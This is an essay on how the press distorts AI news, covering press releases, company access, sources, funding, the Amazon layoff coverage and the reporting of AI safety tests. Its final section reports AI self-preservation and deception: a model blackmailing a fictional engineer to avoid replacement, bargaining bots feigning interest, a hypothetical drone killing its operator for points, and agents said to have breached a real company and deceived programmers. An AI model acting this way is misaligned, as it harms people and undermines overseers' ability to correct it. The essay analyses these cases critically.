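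Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's authors, replied that the press was misrepresenting the study and that the authors had never advocated such language. Bergstrom answered that scientists can't vet a newspaper's story but can vet their university's release, and have a duty to do so. Cutts largely agrees with Bergstrom about releases, which she calls advertisements that institutions write to catch the media's attention. She says scientists have no such control over news outlets. Dubey works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Brian Christian is the only one of the five authors at Berkeley, so this duty would have fallen first on him.

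The ten-minute claim also predates Berkeley's release. Carnegie Mellon University, where the first author studies, had already recirculated Cramer's May article, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (2026). In June, NewsNation's *Using AI for just minutes reduces focus and persistence, new study warns* (2026) quoted the researchers as writing that "just 10-15 minutes of AI interaction" could cause significant impairments. The paper's conclusion contains a nearly identical sentence that doesn't mention time. If NewsNation quoted the sentence accurately, the researchers used the phrase themselves in another version of the paper.

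Dubey had also warned of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of", according to Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*. A 15-minute experiment can't support that claim. He is right that he didn't write Berkeley's headline, but he and his co-authors had given reporters much of the material for it. The case also shows why a correlation between releases and news is hard to interpret, because the same overstatement appeared in news stories months before the release.

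Later stories distorted the research to varying degrees. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* put the claim in its headline but opened with an accurate sentence about people giving up on similar tasks once the help was gone. In China, *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (roughly "ten minutes of AI cuts human focus", 2026) described the second experiment as repeating the first. It also reported that the people who lost the chatbot either answered wrongly or gave up, when they had solved 71 per cent of the problems.

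### Briefings, demonstrations and exclusive access

A company with a new product often shows its material early to selected reporters who agree not to publish before a set time, an arrangement called an embargo. The company gets many stories at once, all based on its own account, and the reporters get time to read and an assurance that no rival will publish first. A careful reporter can use that time to call outside experts, if the terms allow it. But independent tests usually come after the product's release, so a reporter who waits for them publishes after other outlets have moved on to other news.

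Demonstrations have the same weakness. In 2024 the start-up Cognition released videos of Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer, when the public had little access to it. In Loewinger, *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 radio report, Julia Angwin, the founder of Proof News, complains that the press wrote about Devin as if the videos proved the claim. The programmer Carl Brown did one of the tasks from the videos himself in 36 minutes. Timestamps visible in Cognition's video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, and Brown found that it had spent some of that time fixing its own errors.

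An interview with a chief executive is harder to get than a video, and reporters may be reluctant to spoil one. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its correspondent said that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, which it had not been trained to know. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out afterwards that Google's public documents listed Bengali text in the training data. Any reporter could have found those documents, but only by looking beyond what the interviewees said.

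### A company with two employees

In April 2026 the New York Times profiled Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and his brother was its only employee. Medvi took in $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the paper by email that he seemed to have won a bet about when such a company would appear.

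Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* called most of the story nonsense and demanded a retraction. Its main evidence was a list of things that the Times had left out:

- Six weeks before the profile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent Medvi a warning letter about marketing that falsely implied its drugs had the agency's approval.
- Thirteen days before it, a class action had accused the company of using affiliates to send deceptive spam.
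- Another suit alleged that a weight-loss tablet from Medvi's main partner, OpenLoop Health, had essentially no effect when swallowed.
- Thousands of advertisements for Medvi were running on Meta's platforms, many under the names of apparently invented doctors, one of them "Professor Albust Dongledore".

The Times did tell readers that Medvi had used altered before-and-after photographs, and that it had displayed newspapers' logos as if they had covered it when it had only advertised with them. But these details appeared after the thirtieth paragraph, and the Times called some of them "shortcuts" that Gallagher had since fixed. Techdirt cites reporting by the technology site Futurism that Medvi was still showing dubious customer photographs the month before the profile, with the same names attached to different people. If so, the profile got facts wrong as well as leaving them out.

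About a week later the Times added an editor's note, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*. In it, the Times acknowledged the legal and regulatory actions and conceded, "Our piece should have included that information". Techdirt had wanted a retraction, but the Times instead updated the article to include the FDA letter and the spam suit.

Techdirt overreached in places. No court had upheld the allegations in the suits, and Gallagher says the FDA letter was about an affiliate with a nearly identical name, although the agency addressed it to his company. Techdirt also asserts that the Times started with a thesis and then looked for a company to fit it, but the article alone can't establish that. The sales figures seem sound, because Medvi let the Times inspect its accounts.

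That access may have been part of the problem. It let the reporter confirm, exclusively, that Medvi's sales were real, and real sales make a company look successful. How Medvi earned the money was a separate question, and the relevant documents were already public. The figure of "two employees" also counted only Medvi's own staff. OpenLoop supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance, so many of the people who made the business work were on another company's payroll.

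### Company spokespeople

When a reporter calls a company for comment, the company can make its case in its own words, and the reporter gets a check on the facts and some protection against a charge of unfairness. Readers seldom learn what else the reporter asked, though this can be more informative than the company's statement. Medvi, for example, responded to the criticism with a statement that largely blamed its affiliates, and Harrison Dupré reports that it didn't answer follow-up questions about its compliance failures and marketing.

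Companies also supply statistics. Loewinger recalls that news outlets repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers earned $90,000 a year. An outlet could truthfully attribute that figure to Uber even if it was wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission later found that Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings, and Uber agreed to a settlement that sent nearly $20 million to drivers.

### Experts with something at stake

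Reporters ask experts to assess what companies tell them, but many experts have interests of their own. A founder or an investor quoted on the future of AI may own shares whose price depends on it. Campaigners gain support and donations when their warnings spread, and professional critics gain subscribers. The reporter gets a clear, quotable opinion before the deadline, but the reader may not learn what the expert stands to gain or what evidence counts against the opinion.

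Early research found that news coverage of AI drew more of its sources from industry than from any other group. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the unique sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities.

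The study's publisher, the Reuters Institute, misreported this result. Its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gave 33 per cent as the share of articles based on industry sources, but the figure was industry's share of unique sources. The two measures can differ widely. If ten articles all quote the same chief executive and each also quotes two academics who appear nowhere else, industry supplies one of 21 unique sources, or about 5 per cent, but appears in every article.

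A 2019 follow-up from the Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 per cent with ties to industry received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. More than half of the scholars had no mentions.

Corporate publicity may explain part of this gap, but the researchers note that companies also hire academics who are already famous. Reporters also return to the same sources out of habit. One British journalist told the researchers that once reporters find someone who "speaks well," they tend to stick with that person for too long. Others admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories, so a scholar who appears once is likely to appear again.

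These figures predate ChatGPT and can't describe coverage in 2026, but more recent work has similar findings. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that people in the commercial technology industry had a disproportionate influence on a sample of New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024. Nielsen's review of the research in Nieman Lab, *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in the established press.

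Counts like these measure who gets to speak, not whether readers end up with a true belief. An article about a new model has to quote the company that made it, and an engineer there may be the only person who knows how a test worked. Executives can also be selective about risk. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that AI could "go quite wrong" and called for regulation. A month later, as Loewinger notes, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to regulate it less strictly in a law then being drafted. The testimony alone gave an incomplete picture of what the company wanted.

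Replacing industry sources with critics would not solve the problem. Loewinger's report on gullible technology journalism interviews three people, all critics of that journalism, while the executives appear only in recordings. One guest endorses the description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids", and the report includes no researcher who might dispute it. Angwin mentions a *Wired* article that disagreed with her, arguing that the technology would improve, and dismisses this as the companies' own argument. She was right about the Devin video, but programming agents have since improved enormously, and someone who heard only these guests would have been badly prepared for that.

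### Who pays for the newsroom

A funder can influence coverage before any source contacts a reporter, by affecting which reporters have jobs and what they have time to investigate. AI companies now pay many publishers. OpenAI has signed agreements to use journalism from the Associated Press, News Corp, the Guardian and others. It has also given money to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The publishers get income that many badly need, and the companies get reliable text and a better relationship with the press.

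The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, reports in *Revealed* (2026) that AI tools favour some outlets that are paid for their work, use other outlets' work for free, and leave out those that block access. An editor might therefore worry about losing an audience as well as a payment. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News*, which draws on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations, warns that too few people have considered what it means for the news industry to depend on technology companies for its AI tools.

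Philanthropies worried about AI's dangers also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays them a stipend. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. A large newspaper may have had only one AI specialist, so paying for a second can noticeably change what it covers.

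Critics of this funding have a reasonable concern. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nieman Lab describes, argues that journalism about possible human extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. On that view, a safety philanthropy can skew the news without editing any stories, by paying for more reporters who take its concerns seriously. A foundation that hired only sceptics of rapid AI progress would skew it in the opposite direction.

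Recipients answer that donors and commercial partners have no say over their stories. Tarbell says its funders don't influence editorial decisions, and the newsrooms that host its fellows edit their work. Some outlets disclose these ties. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, has told readers that its parent company has an agreement with OpenAI and that the main donor to one of its funders was an early investor in Anthropic. It adds that the funder has no editorial input.

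Such a rule protects individual stories, but it doesn't address the concern about which subjects get a reporter. A funder's interest also doesn't prove that the coverage is slanted. Comparing how funded and unfunded reporters at the same outlet covered the same events would provide better evidence.

Publishers can also have a financial reason to be hostile to AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and its publisher, Sulzberger, later urged the industry to fight AI platforms in the speech *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. The Times still published the profile of Medvi, an AI success story, which a reader would not have expected from its owner's interests alone.

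## How reporters join true details into a storyline

After gathering facts, a reporter has to turn them into a **storyline**, an account of what is happening and why. Reporters and editors routinely do this by leaving facts out, choosing which of a speaker's words to quote, setting two facts side by side so that one seems to explain the other, deciding what comes first, and writing a headline.

### One announcement, several storylines

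On 28 January 2026, Amazon (2026) announced cuts of about 16,000 roles in a message to staff from its head of human resources, Beth Galetti. Galetti gave the purpose as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and her message did not mention AI. She explained that some teams had not finished a reorganisation begun in October, when Amazon cut 14,000 roles.

In *The Dangers of "Vibe Reporting" About AI*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport compared two of the news stories that followed. By his account, the business site Quartz put a quotation from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, beneath a headline implying that AI was taking jobs. The article gave the number of people affected and the benefits they would receive, quoted executives who would not rule out further job losses, and mentioned Amazon's reputation for a cut-throat culture. It never said that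 AI had replaced anyone, but nothing in it contradicted that idea.

The television network CNBC described the same cuts as an attempt to slim down after a pandemic hiring spree. It quoted Galetti's reason, traced Amazon's layoffs back to 2022 and 2023, and noted that the latest ones coincided with heavy investment in AI. Newport calls the Quartz approach "vibe reporting". He says the reporter starts from a common fear and reinforces it with omissions and loosely related quotations, without making a checkable claim.

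Three other stories from the same day suggest that newsrooms cannot be sorted neatly into careful and careless ones. The Utah news site KSL ran a Reuters report, *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency*. The German broadcaster DW ran *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026), which drew on Reuters and Associated Press copy. The Seattle public radio station KUOW ran its own report, *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026). The table shows which of seven relevant facts each story included.

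| Fact | KSL (Reuters) | Hallam | Nickelsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon says it is removing bureaucracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon says it overhired in the pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jassy predicted in 2025 that AI would reduce corporate jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jassy denied that AI was behind the cuts | No | No | Yes |
| Outside experts think the cuts free money for data centres | No | No | Yes |
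| Some executives expect companies to use AI as an excuse for layoffs | Yes | No | No |
| The cuts as a share of corporate staff | Yes | Yes | No |

All three stories included the company's official reasons, so none fits Newport's description of Quartz. But the two based on agency copy included Jassy's prediction about AI in the coming years without his denial about Amazon's actual cuts. Readers who saw only the prediction would naturally assume it had started to come true.

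### What "because of AI" could mean

Newport assumes in his complaint that AI did not cause the layoffs. Whether that is true depends on which of at least three causal claims a reader has in mind. AI tools might already do the work of the people who left. Amazon might have reduced its spending on salaries to pay for data centres and other AI projects. Or managers might have cut staff because they expected the remaining employees to cover the work by using AI.

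Little evidence supported the first claim in January 2026. Jassy denied it, and Nickelsburg found few signs that AI was replacing jobs outright. A few days later, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported an analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre. But national employment data can't show why one company dismissed particular people, and a finding from early 2026 is weak evidence of how better AI systems have affected jobs since.

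The second claim has more evidence behind it. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas coaches businesses, told Nickelsburg that technology companies were under pressure to make cuts because of their investments. He was much less sure that they were replacing jobs with AI. Jassy said the October cuts were not financially driven, but Galetti, in the message announcing them, wrote of "shifting resources" towards the company's "biggest bets".

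The third has some support from inside Amazon. Two senior employees, who asked Nickelsburg not to name them because they feared losing their jobs, said managers now expected staff to make up for missing colleagues by using AI. They shared screenshots of a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often people used the tools. The employees expected this usage to count in performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson denied that it did. Two anonymous accounts can't prove that a company of this size has such a policy, but the employees could know things about their own teams that a press statement would leave out.

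A headline that mentions AI and layoffs together could therefore be accurate about budgets and still leave most readers believing that software now does the laid-off workers' jobs. The reporter never has to say which of the three causes applies, because readers assume one.

### Is Newport's account fair?

Newport is probably right about the impression that Quartz gave, but his own explanation of the layoffs is also selective. His most important omission is Galetti's October message, in which Amazon brought up AI without a reporter's prompting. She asked why a company that was performing well should cut jobs, and answered that the world was changing quickly. She called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and said it let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon was convinced that it had to be "organized more leanly".

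This statement made AI part of Amazon's published reasoning, though it was not a claim that AI had replaced 14,000 people. Since Galetti presented the January cuts as unfinished work from October, the reasoning plausibly covers both rounds. Newport writes that CNBC "correctly" attributed the layoffs to bureaucracy left over from the hiring boom. CNBC correctly reported Amazon's explanation, but that explanation is only the company's claim about its own motives. It's hard to guess how Amazon's interests would affect that claim. Amazon may not want its staff to think that AI is coming for their jobs, but because it sells AI services, it might be glad for customers to think so.

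He also says that Amazon's layoffs began in 2022 and 2023, before the release of ChatGPT, which is only partly right. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Reuters dates Amazon's earlier cuts of 27,000 jobs to late 2022 and early 2023, so some came after the release. The error hardly weakens his argument, because a chatbot a few months old had not taken over the work of thousands of Amazon employees. The earlier rounds still show that the company could make large cuts without AI to replace anyone.

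Newport also supposes that Amazon saved money by "firing managers". Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) likewise placed Amazon among companies that have targeted managers. But CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reported on a filing that listed the job titles of 2,200 people Amazon had laid off in Washington State. Software development engineers were the largest group. Product and project managers were also among the larger groups, but people with those titles may not supervise anyone.

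The filing doesn't prove Newport wrong. It covers about 14 per cent of the 16,000 jobs, all in the state where Amazon has its headquarters. Engineers could be the largest group dismissed there simply because Amazon employs so many of them. To find out whether Amazon singled out managers, a reporter would need to know how many managers and engineers it had before the cuts. But the filing does rule out the idea that nearly everyone leaving was a supervisor. That matters to readers worried about AI, since programming is one of the jobs that AI systems do best.

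Newport also claims that Quartz "clearly wanted" readers to blame AI, but a reporter might have written the same story in good faith because they remembered Jassy's prediction and thought it was the most interesting thing he had said about jobs.

### What Jassy said

Selective quotation is easiest to see when a full transcript exists. Eight days before the announcement, Jassy spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Haute Lifestyle published a transcript, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Speaks with CNBC’s Becky Quick* (2026). Quick reminded him that he had expected AI to lead to fewer jobs at Amazon but had said it was not the reason for the October cuts. "Yeah, it wasn't," he replied, and attributed the cuts to culture and the wish to move quickly.

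He then said that AI would affect jobs over time, and immediately added, "They're not in a significant way yet". He expected Amazon to need fewer people for coding, customer service, research and analytics. He also said the company was hiring in AI, robotics and other fields, and that new kinds of jobs would appear, as the job of cloud architect had.

A reporter could draw at least three stories from this one answer, each using an exact quotation. Quoting only the forecast about coding and customer service would make Jassy sound as if he were preparing to replace his staff. Quoting only "It wasn't" would make AI seem irrelevant, and quoting only the passage on new jobs would make him sound like an optimist. He held all three views, and they are consistent because they concern different periods and different kinds of work.

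His earlier remarks about the October cuts had the same structure. According to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*, he called them "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", which left open the possibility that AI could drive later cuts. Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) began *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, added that they weren't about AI taking jobs either, and ended with "It's culture". The headline summarized his denial fairly but omitted that he had limited it to the present.

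CRN made a different mistake when it summarized the two rounds of layoffs. It recalled Jassy's prediction that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, then said that Amazon's leaders had not talked about AI's impact on the decisions when the cuts came. That was false, because Galetti had discussed AI in her October message and Jassy had denied that it was the cause. The error also makes the company look evasive about a question its chief executive had answered directly.

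### Joining two facts with "as"

The KSL headline uses the word "as" to join two facts, that Amazon cut jobs and that it was pushing AI. "As" can mean merely "while", which commits the writer to very little, but here it implies that the push for AI led to the cuts. "Because" would state that cause openly, and an editor could then ask for the evidence.

Further down, Reuters made the connection more explicit by claiming that the cuts "underscore" how AI is changing corporate workforces. It supported this by describing what AI assistants can do and recalling Jassy's prediction, but neither shows that AI assistants had taken over any of the work in question. Reuters also wrote that Amazon had blamed AI and its culture for the October cuts, which makes Galetti's argument about the need to be lean sound more like an admission. To its credit, Reuters then reported that two executives at Davos expected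 companies to use AI as an excuse for cuts they were planning anyway, which gave readers who got that far some reason to doubt the headline.

KSL put a box above the article with "key takeaways" that were written with the help of language models and reviewed by its editors. The third takeaway states that "AI advancements drive the workforce changes" and that further reductions are possible, and it ends by naming Galetti as the source. She had left further reductions open, but her January message doesn't mention AI. The attribution could lead a reader to think she had given AI as the cause.

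Reuters misleadingly suggested a link by mentioning AI alongside the layoffs and adding a general remark about corporate workforces. Whoever or whatever drafted the summary then stated, without support, that AI directly caused the layoffs, perhaps because a takeaway is too short to include both facts and explain that the relationship between them is uncertain. Human readers may well simplify the story in the same way when they tell a friend about it.

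At the end of 2026, newsrooms were still linking Amazon's layoffs to its technology business. In December the company confirmed that it was cutting fewer than 1,000 corporate jobs, and Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, mentioned in the headline that the cuts came during Amazon's annual cloud conference. The timing is accurate and perhaps awkward for the company, but it doesn't explain why the jobs were cut. On the entertainment site Baller Alert, Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, put the denial in the headline, but the article's summary contrasted billions in AI spending with a company that "insists" AI is not behind the cuts. "Insists" usually signals that the writer expects disbelief, and it invites readers to doubt a denial that "says" would have reported neutrally.

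### Order, captions and the first explanation

The order of facts matters most to people who stop reading early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used a subheading about Amazon's plans to replace corporate workers with AI, and reported much lower down that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had attributed the previous cuts to culture, not to AI or the company's finances. Someone who read only the top would miss Jassy's explanation and see the AI plans placed where they seemed to explain the day's news.

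The Inquirer also reported that Amazon's quarterly profit had jumped nearly 40 per cent to about $21 billion, and that the company was not in financial trouble. This is useful because it rules out the most familiar reason for mass layoffs. But it leaves readers looking for another reason, and they have already read one in the subheading.

The headline of Hallam's DW story calls Amazon's cuts a "post-pandemic downsize", and the story discusses AI near the end. But the caption under the main photograph, which shows parcels on a conveyor belt at an Amazon innovation centre, repeats Jassy's prediction that AI and automation would reduce the number of corporate jobs. Readers who glance at the picture and caption could attribute the cuts to a different cause than readers who remember the headline. The parcels may also make them think of warehouse robots, although Amazon was cutting office staff.

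The headline and photograph of Rogelberg's Fortune article are similarly mismatched. The headline raises the possibility of "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, and the photograph shows Jassy. Amazon is a poor example of this because it had attributed its latest cuts to bureaucracy, as the caption accurately notes, and Jassy had repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. Galetti's October message is the best evidence for including the company.

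### One per cent or one in 22

Amazon's total workforce is the wrong denominator for judging the 16,000 job cuts, but a commenter on Newport's essay used it to complain of "denominator blindness". The commenter correctly noted that the cuts were almost exactly 1 per cent of that workforce, and said a headline giving that figure would attract few clicks.

Reuters gives Amazon's workforce as 1.58 million people, most of them in warehouses. The January announcement concerned corporate jobs, of which Amazon had around 350,000 according to City AM's *Amazon confirms 16,000 job cuts after internal email error*. The two totals give very different shares:

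| Cuts | Share of all employees | Share of corporate employees |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 in January | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 30,000 since October | 1.9% | 8.6% |

Reuters put the second corporate figure at nearly 10 per cent, which implies a somewhat smaller corporate workforce than City AM's figure does. On either estimate, the commenter's proposed headline would make the cuts look much milder than they were for the people at risk. If the cuts had fallen evenly, an Amazon office worker would have had roughly a one in 22 chance of losing their job in the January round and about a one in 12 chance across both rounds. A headline that gave only "16,000" would omit the size of both the corporate and the total workforce. Using "1 per cent" would compare the cuts with the total workforce, which makes them look smallest.

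The total for all employees suits other questions, such as what share of Amazon's whole workforce was affected. Reuters and Hallam printed both comparisons in one sentence.

The same confusion affects the pandemic explanation. Nickelsburg reports that Amazon's headcount roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, and the Inquirer also mentions a doubling. Most Amazon employees work in warehouses and distribution centres, so the figure mostly reflects those jobs, but many readers will take it as proof that the company had too many office workers. If Amazon has 1.5 million employees now and had half that in 2019, the total could have doubled with no growth in its 350,000 corporate jobs. That almost certainly isn't what happened, and Amazon itself says it overhired.

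Matt McClain, whom Amazon laid off in October, offers a better-informed view. He had joined in 2020 to help forecast how many employees the company would need. He told Nickelsburg that Amazon had hired the people it needed at the time, then needed fewer when growth slowed. On his account, the hiring was reasonable and circumstances changed, whereas "overhired" suggests a mistake in 2020 or 2021. He was describing recruitment in particular, where demand for staff collapses as soon as a company stops growing, so his experience may not apply to engineers.

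### A reporter's defence

Nickelsburg built much of her story around McClain, following him from the hiring boom to his dismissal. His career lets readers follow a sequence of causes that would be hard to see in a list of figures, and he had worked on the forecasts at issue, but one man's career can't show why 30,000 jobs disappeared. Her storyline, in which a war for talent gave way to a race for AI, is an interpretation. She also reported the company's denial, so readers have the means to reject her interpretation.

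Cade Metz of the New York Times has defended a more contentious choice, presenting the Rationalist movement as something like a religion. His August 2025 article was about Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, where members of the movement hold events. Rationalists have warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Zack M. Davis, who devised the coin example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, interviewed Metz about the article and published the conversation. Davis objected in particular to the phrase "near-religious" as a description of the movement's concerns about AI, arguing that the sentence would have been perfectly informative without it.

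Metz answered that his job was to explain what was going on to people with no experience of the technology industry or the community. That meant taking information from many people and deciding how to bring it together. He added that Google would not necessarily agree with every word he wrote about it either.

Much of this argument is sound. A newcomer can't learn a movement's history from a list of its beliefs, and a comparison with something familiar quickly shows that its members gather, share convictions and organise parts of their lives around them. Members of a group are also poor judges of how it looks from outside. If they could veto any comparison they disliked, reporters could publish little except what their subjects wanted to hear. Metz's sentence also explicitly left open whether the concerns were right.

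But the need to make decisions doesn't justify any particular one. A reporter can fairly describe how a ceremony or a community resembles a religion. Metz applied the adjective to the concerns themselves, and many readers will infer that people hold them on faith, without arguments that an outsider could examine. Whether the concerns about AI are justified depends on the arguments for them, not on the ceremonies or communities of the people who hold them. The lay readers Metz wanted to help are the most likely to rely on the adjective, because they don't know the subject well enough to set it aside.

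### Selection that helps the reader

In their stories about Amazon's job cuts, Hallam left out the details of severance pay, and Nickelsburg left out an email about "Project Dawn" that Amazon had sent to some of its staff by mistake. Those omissions are reasonable because neither detail helps explain why Amazon cut the jobs. Jassy's denial that AI was the cause is relevant to that question. A reporter who prints his prediction about AI has a particular reason to include the denial, because the prediction can lead readers to conclude that AI caused the cuts. Readers may still decide not to believe Jassy.

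The same standard applies to the storyline. A reporter who believes that AI caused the cuts should say in what sense and give the evidence, and one who doesn't know can say so. Implying a cause through a conjunction or a photograph leaves readers with a conclusion that nobody in the newsroom has had to defend.

Lack of space is a weak excuse here, because a reporter could have written this in fewer than 50 words: "Amazon is cutting 16,000 corporate jobs, about one in 22, to reduce bureaucracy. Its chief executive denies that AI is replacing the workers but expects it to reduce office jobs in future. Some analysts think the company is saving money for data centres." This version omits the pandemic, the October message and the engineers in Washington, which belong in a longer article, but a reader would not mistake Jassy's forecast for an account of what had already happened.

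## Laboratory tests reported as events, and events dismissed as tests

Stories about AI safety tests can mislead readers about whether anyone real was affected. Testers often invent a company, its staff and their emails, so an accurate report that an agent threatened an engineer may describe an engineer who doesn't exist. In 2026, however, agents under test broke into a real company's systems and tried to deceive real programmers. Some commentators attributed those events to careless engineering or to software following instructions, and left out facts that their explanations didn't account for.

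### How a safety test is built

A tester gives a model a task, a setting and some tools, lets it work, and examines the record of what it did. Each attempt is called a run, and testers usually need many runs because the same model can act differently each time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and considers the second question much harder.

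News stories often confuse laboratory tests with real events. A test of hacking ability is meant to find the most a model can achieve, so testers remove obstacles that an ordinary user would face. Success in such a test is good evidence that the model can hack, but poor evidence of how often it would attack anyone in normal use.

The meaning of a test result depends first on whether the people and computers in the scenario are real or another program is making up their replies. A model can also recognise a staged scenario and act differently because of it, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell simulated scenarios from real use.

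The result of a test also depends on the tester's instructions, which may forbid an action, urge the model to pursue its goal regardless, or not mention the action at all. The available options matter too. If the tester has closed off every acceptable route to the goal, the result describes what the model does when it must either give up the goal or do something unacceptable. To work out how often a model behaves this way, the reader needs to know the number of runs and which model made them.

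Reporters mention safeguards more often than any other test condition but explain them least. Companies usually sell a model with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies, and also train the model itself to refuse. "With the guardrails off" could therefore mean that the classifiers were switched off or that the model's trained refusals were reduced. Switching off a classifier removes a barrier around the model but does not tell the model to attack anybody, whereas reducing its trained refusals changes how the model itself tends to act.

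### Facebook's bots and the Air Force drone

In June 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about training bots to bargain. Two bots had to divide some books, hats and balls. Each had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The researchers trained the bots on conversations between people, then let them practise against each other for points. When both bots kept learning, they drifted from English into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because they earned points for good deals regardless of grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learned, and continued the research.

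Six weeks later the technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The bots had moved away from English, and the researchers had changed the settings to stop it, but nobody had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, objected that adjusting an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

The paper also reported that some bots had learned to feign interest in an item they did not value, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic. This finding was more relevant to safety, and a reporter who wanted to alarm people could have done so accurately by describing it.

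In a 2023 talk for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation that had never been run. He said an AI-controlled drone had earned points for destroying targets and had killed the human operator who sometimes told it not to. He said that when it lost points for killing the operator, it attacked the communication tower instead. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

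According to the technology newsletter dot.LA, updates by Vice and Insider first suggested that somebody other than the Air Force had run the simulation, then established that nobody had. Hamilton had been describing a thought experiment that came from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, but called the result a "plausible outcome".

A story that attributed the account to Hamilton accurately reported what he had said, much as the New York Times accurately reported what the Iraqi defector had said. Hamilton's job made him a believable source. But a real test has a date, a number of runs and usually a document, and a reporter who had asked for any of these would probably have discovered the problem.

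dot.LA used the mistake to argue that coverage of AI had become breathless, which was fair. It went on to place claims about AI catastrophe "entirely in the realm of science fiction", and for that the drone story is no evidence either way. Hamilton's example illustrates an old concern in AI research, that a system rewarded for a score may find a way to raise it that nobody intended. The concern was no weaker after the correction than before the talk.

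### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described a test in which the model was asked to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave the model access to the company's emails. The model could learn from them that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

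Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also used blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic plainly stated the main condition of the test, which it had designed so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". When the model had other ways to argue against its replacement, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them. The system card called extreme actions of this type "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84 per cent blackmail rate because that rate covers only this scenario, which was unusual among all the situations in which Anthropic tested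 the model.

TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC ran "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the test had left the model little choice. Someone who read only the headlines would probably think that Anthropic's own engineers had tried to switch the model off and had received threats. The words "when" and "if" also make the blackmail sound habitual, although it had only appeared in a test that gave the model a motive, a secret to use and no better option.

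The drama in the headlines was already in Anthropic's own wording. It headed the passage "Opportunistic blackmail" and wrote of the model attempting to blackmail people. A company has some reason to choose a memorable test if it wants readers to notice a danger, and perhaps also how capable its product is. But Anthropic published the test conditions in the same paragraph, so reporters could have included them.

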